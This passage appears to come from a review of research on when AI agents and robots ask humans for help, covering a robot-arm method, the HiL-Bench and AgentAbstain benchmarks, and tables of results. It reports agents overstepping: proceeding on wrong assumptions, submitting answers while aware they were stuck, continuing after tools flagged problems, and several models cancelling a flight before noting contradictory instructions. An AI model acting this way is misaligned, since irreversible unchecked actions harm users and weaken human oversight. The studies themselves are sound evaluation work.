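Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in an environment where the trees were red instead of green as in the simulator, a harmless difference. When they skipped the step that removes irrelevant features, the rule classified every scene with a red tree as a blind spot of the agent and left the human in control throughout. The humans in these tests were programs, and the method does not cover states in which both the agent and the human are likely to err.

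### Asking a question or requesting a takeover

Requests for help also differ in how much work they require, since answering a question takes less than steering a robot. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) let a robot arm choose between these two kinds of help. The arm's policy proposes ten plans, a world model predicts each plan's outcome, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. It then gives a probability to each distinct outcome and to the answer "none of these". Conformal calibration sets a cut-off intended to keep all the right options in at least 85% of cases.

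If only one plan passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks a question, such as which bin the user meant. If only "none of these" passes, it asks a person to take the controls and learns from the correction. KnowNo, the earlier rule for robots that plan with language models, assumes the robot can carry out whichever option the person picks.

The table shows the average share of steps that needed human help. HG-DAgger relies on a human watching the agent. With Ensemble-DAgger, the agent asks for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree.

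| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Place a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a question as one step of help, which understates the human effort the new method requires if a person needs several seconds to read it and reply. They also leave out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

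With ambiguous instructions for the cup, the original policy succeeded in 35% of 20 trials. Asking questions raised this to 65%, and further training on the human corrections raised it to 80%. After the same number of corrected runs, HG-DAgger reached 55% and Ensemble-DAgger 50%. A version that chose between plans without calibration also reached 50%, because the vision-language model was overconfident about what the user wanted. The calibration assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. Yuan and colleagues also drew the test instructions from the same list they used for calibration, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle new kinds of requests.

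### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain language, but recent tests suggest that they often fail to ask when they need to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a language model acting as a colleague, which gave a missing detail only if the question was about it.

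The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for the missing ones.

| Model | Database, all details | Database, must ask | Programming, all details | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
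| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

Missing a single detail fails the task in this benchmark. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details. If a task lacks four details and the agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in about 14% of attempts, and it will do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the measured 39%, so a moderate weakness in asking can explain a large drop in completed tasks.

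The GPT models seldom asked questions and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but many were too broad. Claude often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Most of the missing details became apparent only during the work. When Claude had to ask without first exploring the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

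To discourage agents from asking about everything, the benchmark also takes the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps they resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the model had learned something general about noticing gaps.

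Sometimes the right response is to refuse, or to ask before doing anything that can't be undone. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as conflicting records or a failed tool. A model scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always refused or always acted would score zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models carried out 81% of the safe tasks correctly but held back in only 59% of the others.

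An agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the models they tested were. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. In one test, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

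Each model attempted each task only once, and another language model judged the replies, so small differences between models mean little. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent that went ahead after one of its tools had returned the warning sign. Better detection alone would not have prevented those failures.
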